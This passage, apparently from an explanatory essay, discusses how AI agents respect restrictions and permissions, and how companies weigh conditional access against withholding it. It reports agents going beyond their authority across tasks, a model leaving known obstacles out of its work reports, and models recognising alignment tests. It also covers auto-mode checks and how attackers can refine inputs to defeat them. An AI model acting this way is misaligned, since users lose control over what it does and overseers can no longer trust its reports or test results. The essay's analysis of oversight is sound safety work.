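In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Under the draft, a model must fail a task if it can complete it only by working around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft also ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Its effect on how models behave is not yet known, because Microsoft had not yet used it in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

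But a model has to recognise a restriction before it can respect it. The agent should try again if the café's booking page fails to load, but stop if the page says that the café doesn't accept automated bookings. Many real obstacles are not clearly either a technical fault or a restriction.

An always-on agent must also remember which permission belongs to which job. OpenAI gave Dots a series of related tasks in which the limits often changed without the user saying so. With five tasks between the first and the last, Dots went moderately beyond its authority in 8.6% of runs, for example by carrying information from one job into another. With ten tasks in between, which a personal agent may handle in a morning, the figure was 19.7%. OpenAI found no severe breaches, and thinks a reasonable user might not mind many of these lapses.

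Telling a model when to ask for confirmation helps less as models improve. In another set of workplace tests, which OpenAI made deliberately difficult, such a policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but cut GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra leaked data about as often with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%), presumably because a model doesn't ask for confirmation when it fails to detect that it is leaking something.

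A company can also decide that no set of conditions makes a model safe enough to sell, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. OpenAI already had confirmations, automatic review and monitoring for its agents, so the decision suggests that it did not trust them to make up for the model's faults. The decision also shows that alignment tests can lead a company to withhold a product. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and it could set a lower standard next time.

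Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Mowshowitz concludes that such tests are becoming more misleading, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside one.

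### What should companies still withhold?

Supporters of conditional access can point out that users often switch off strict limits. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant requests were leading its engineers to turn off the checks entirely. A check that catches 89% of dangerous commands and stays on protects people better than a stricter one that they disable. Interruptions also slow work. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it complete about 25% more code changes.

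Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he still wants developers to focus on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if triggered in the wrong way. He objects to relying on a success rate when an attacker can choose the input. A check that fails on one in a thousand ordinary emails may fail every time on a message that an attacker has spent a month refining.

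A low failure rate is reassuring if the worst an agent could do is book the wrong table, but it is little comfort if the agent could empty a savings account. Giving an agent access with conditions is therefore reasonable for errands that someone can undo or whose cost is capped, such as a purchase with a single-use card. The case for withholding access is strongest where the harm would be large and permanent.

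Even the companies most confident in their checks set some limits of this kind, as Anthropic did with Duet and money transfers. Auto mode is supposed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to send them has to leave the mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users would lose very little by giving up some of the most dangerous access. For example, a mail provider could hide password resets and login codes from any connected agent. The assistant could still answer Anya, but the stranger couldn't use it to get into the user's other accounts.
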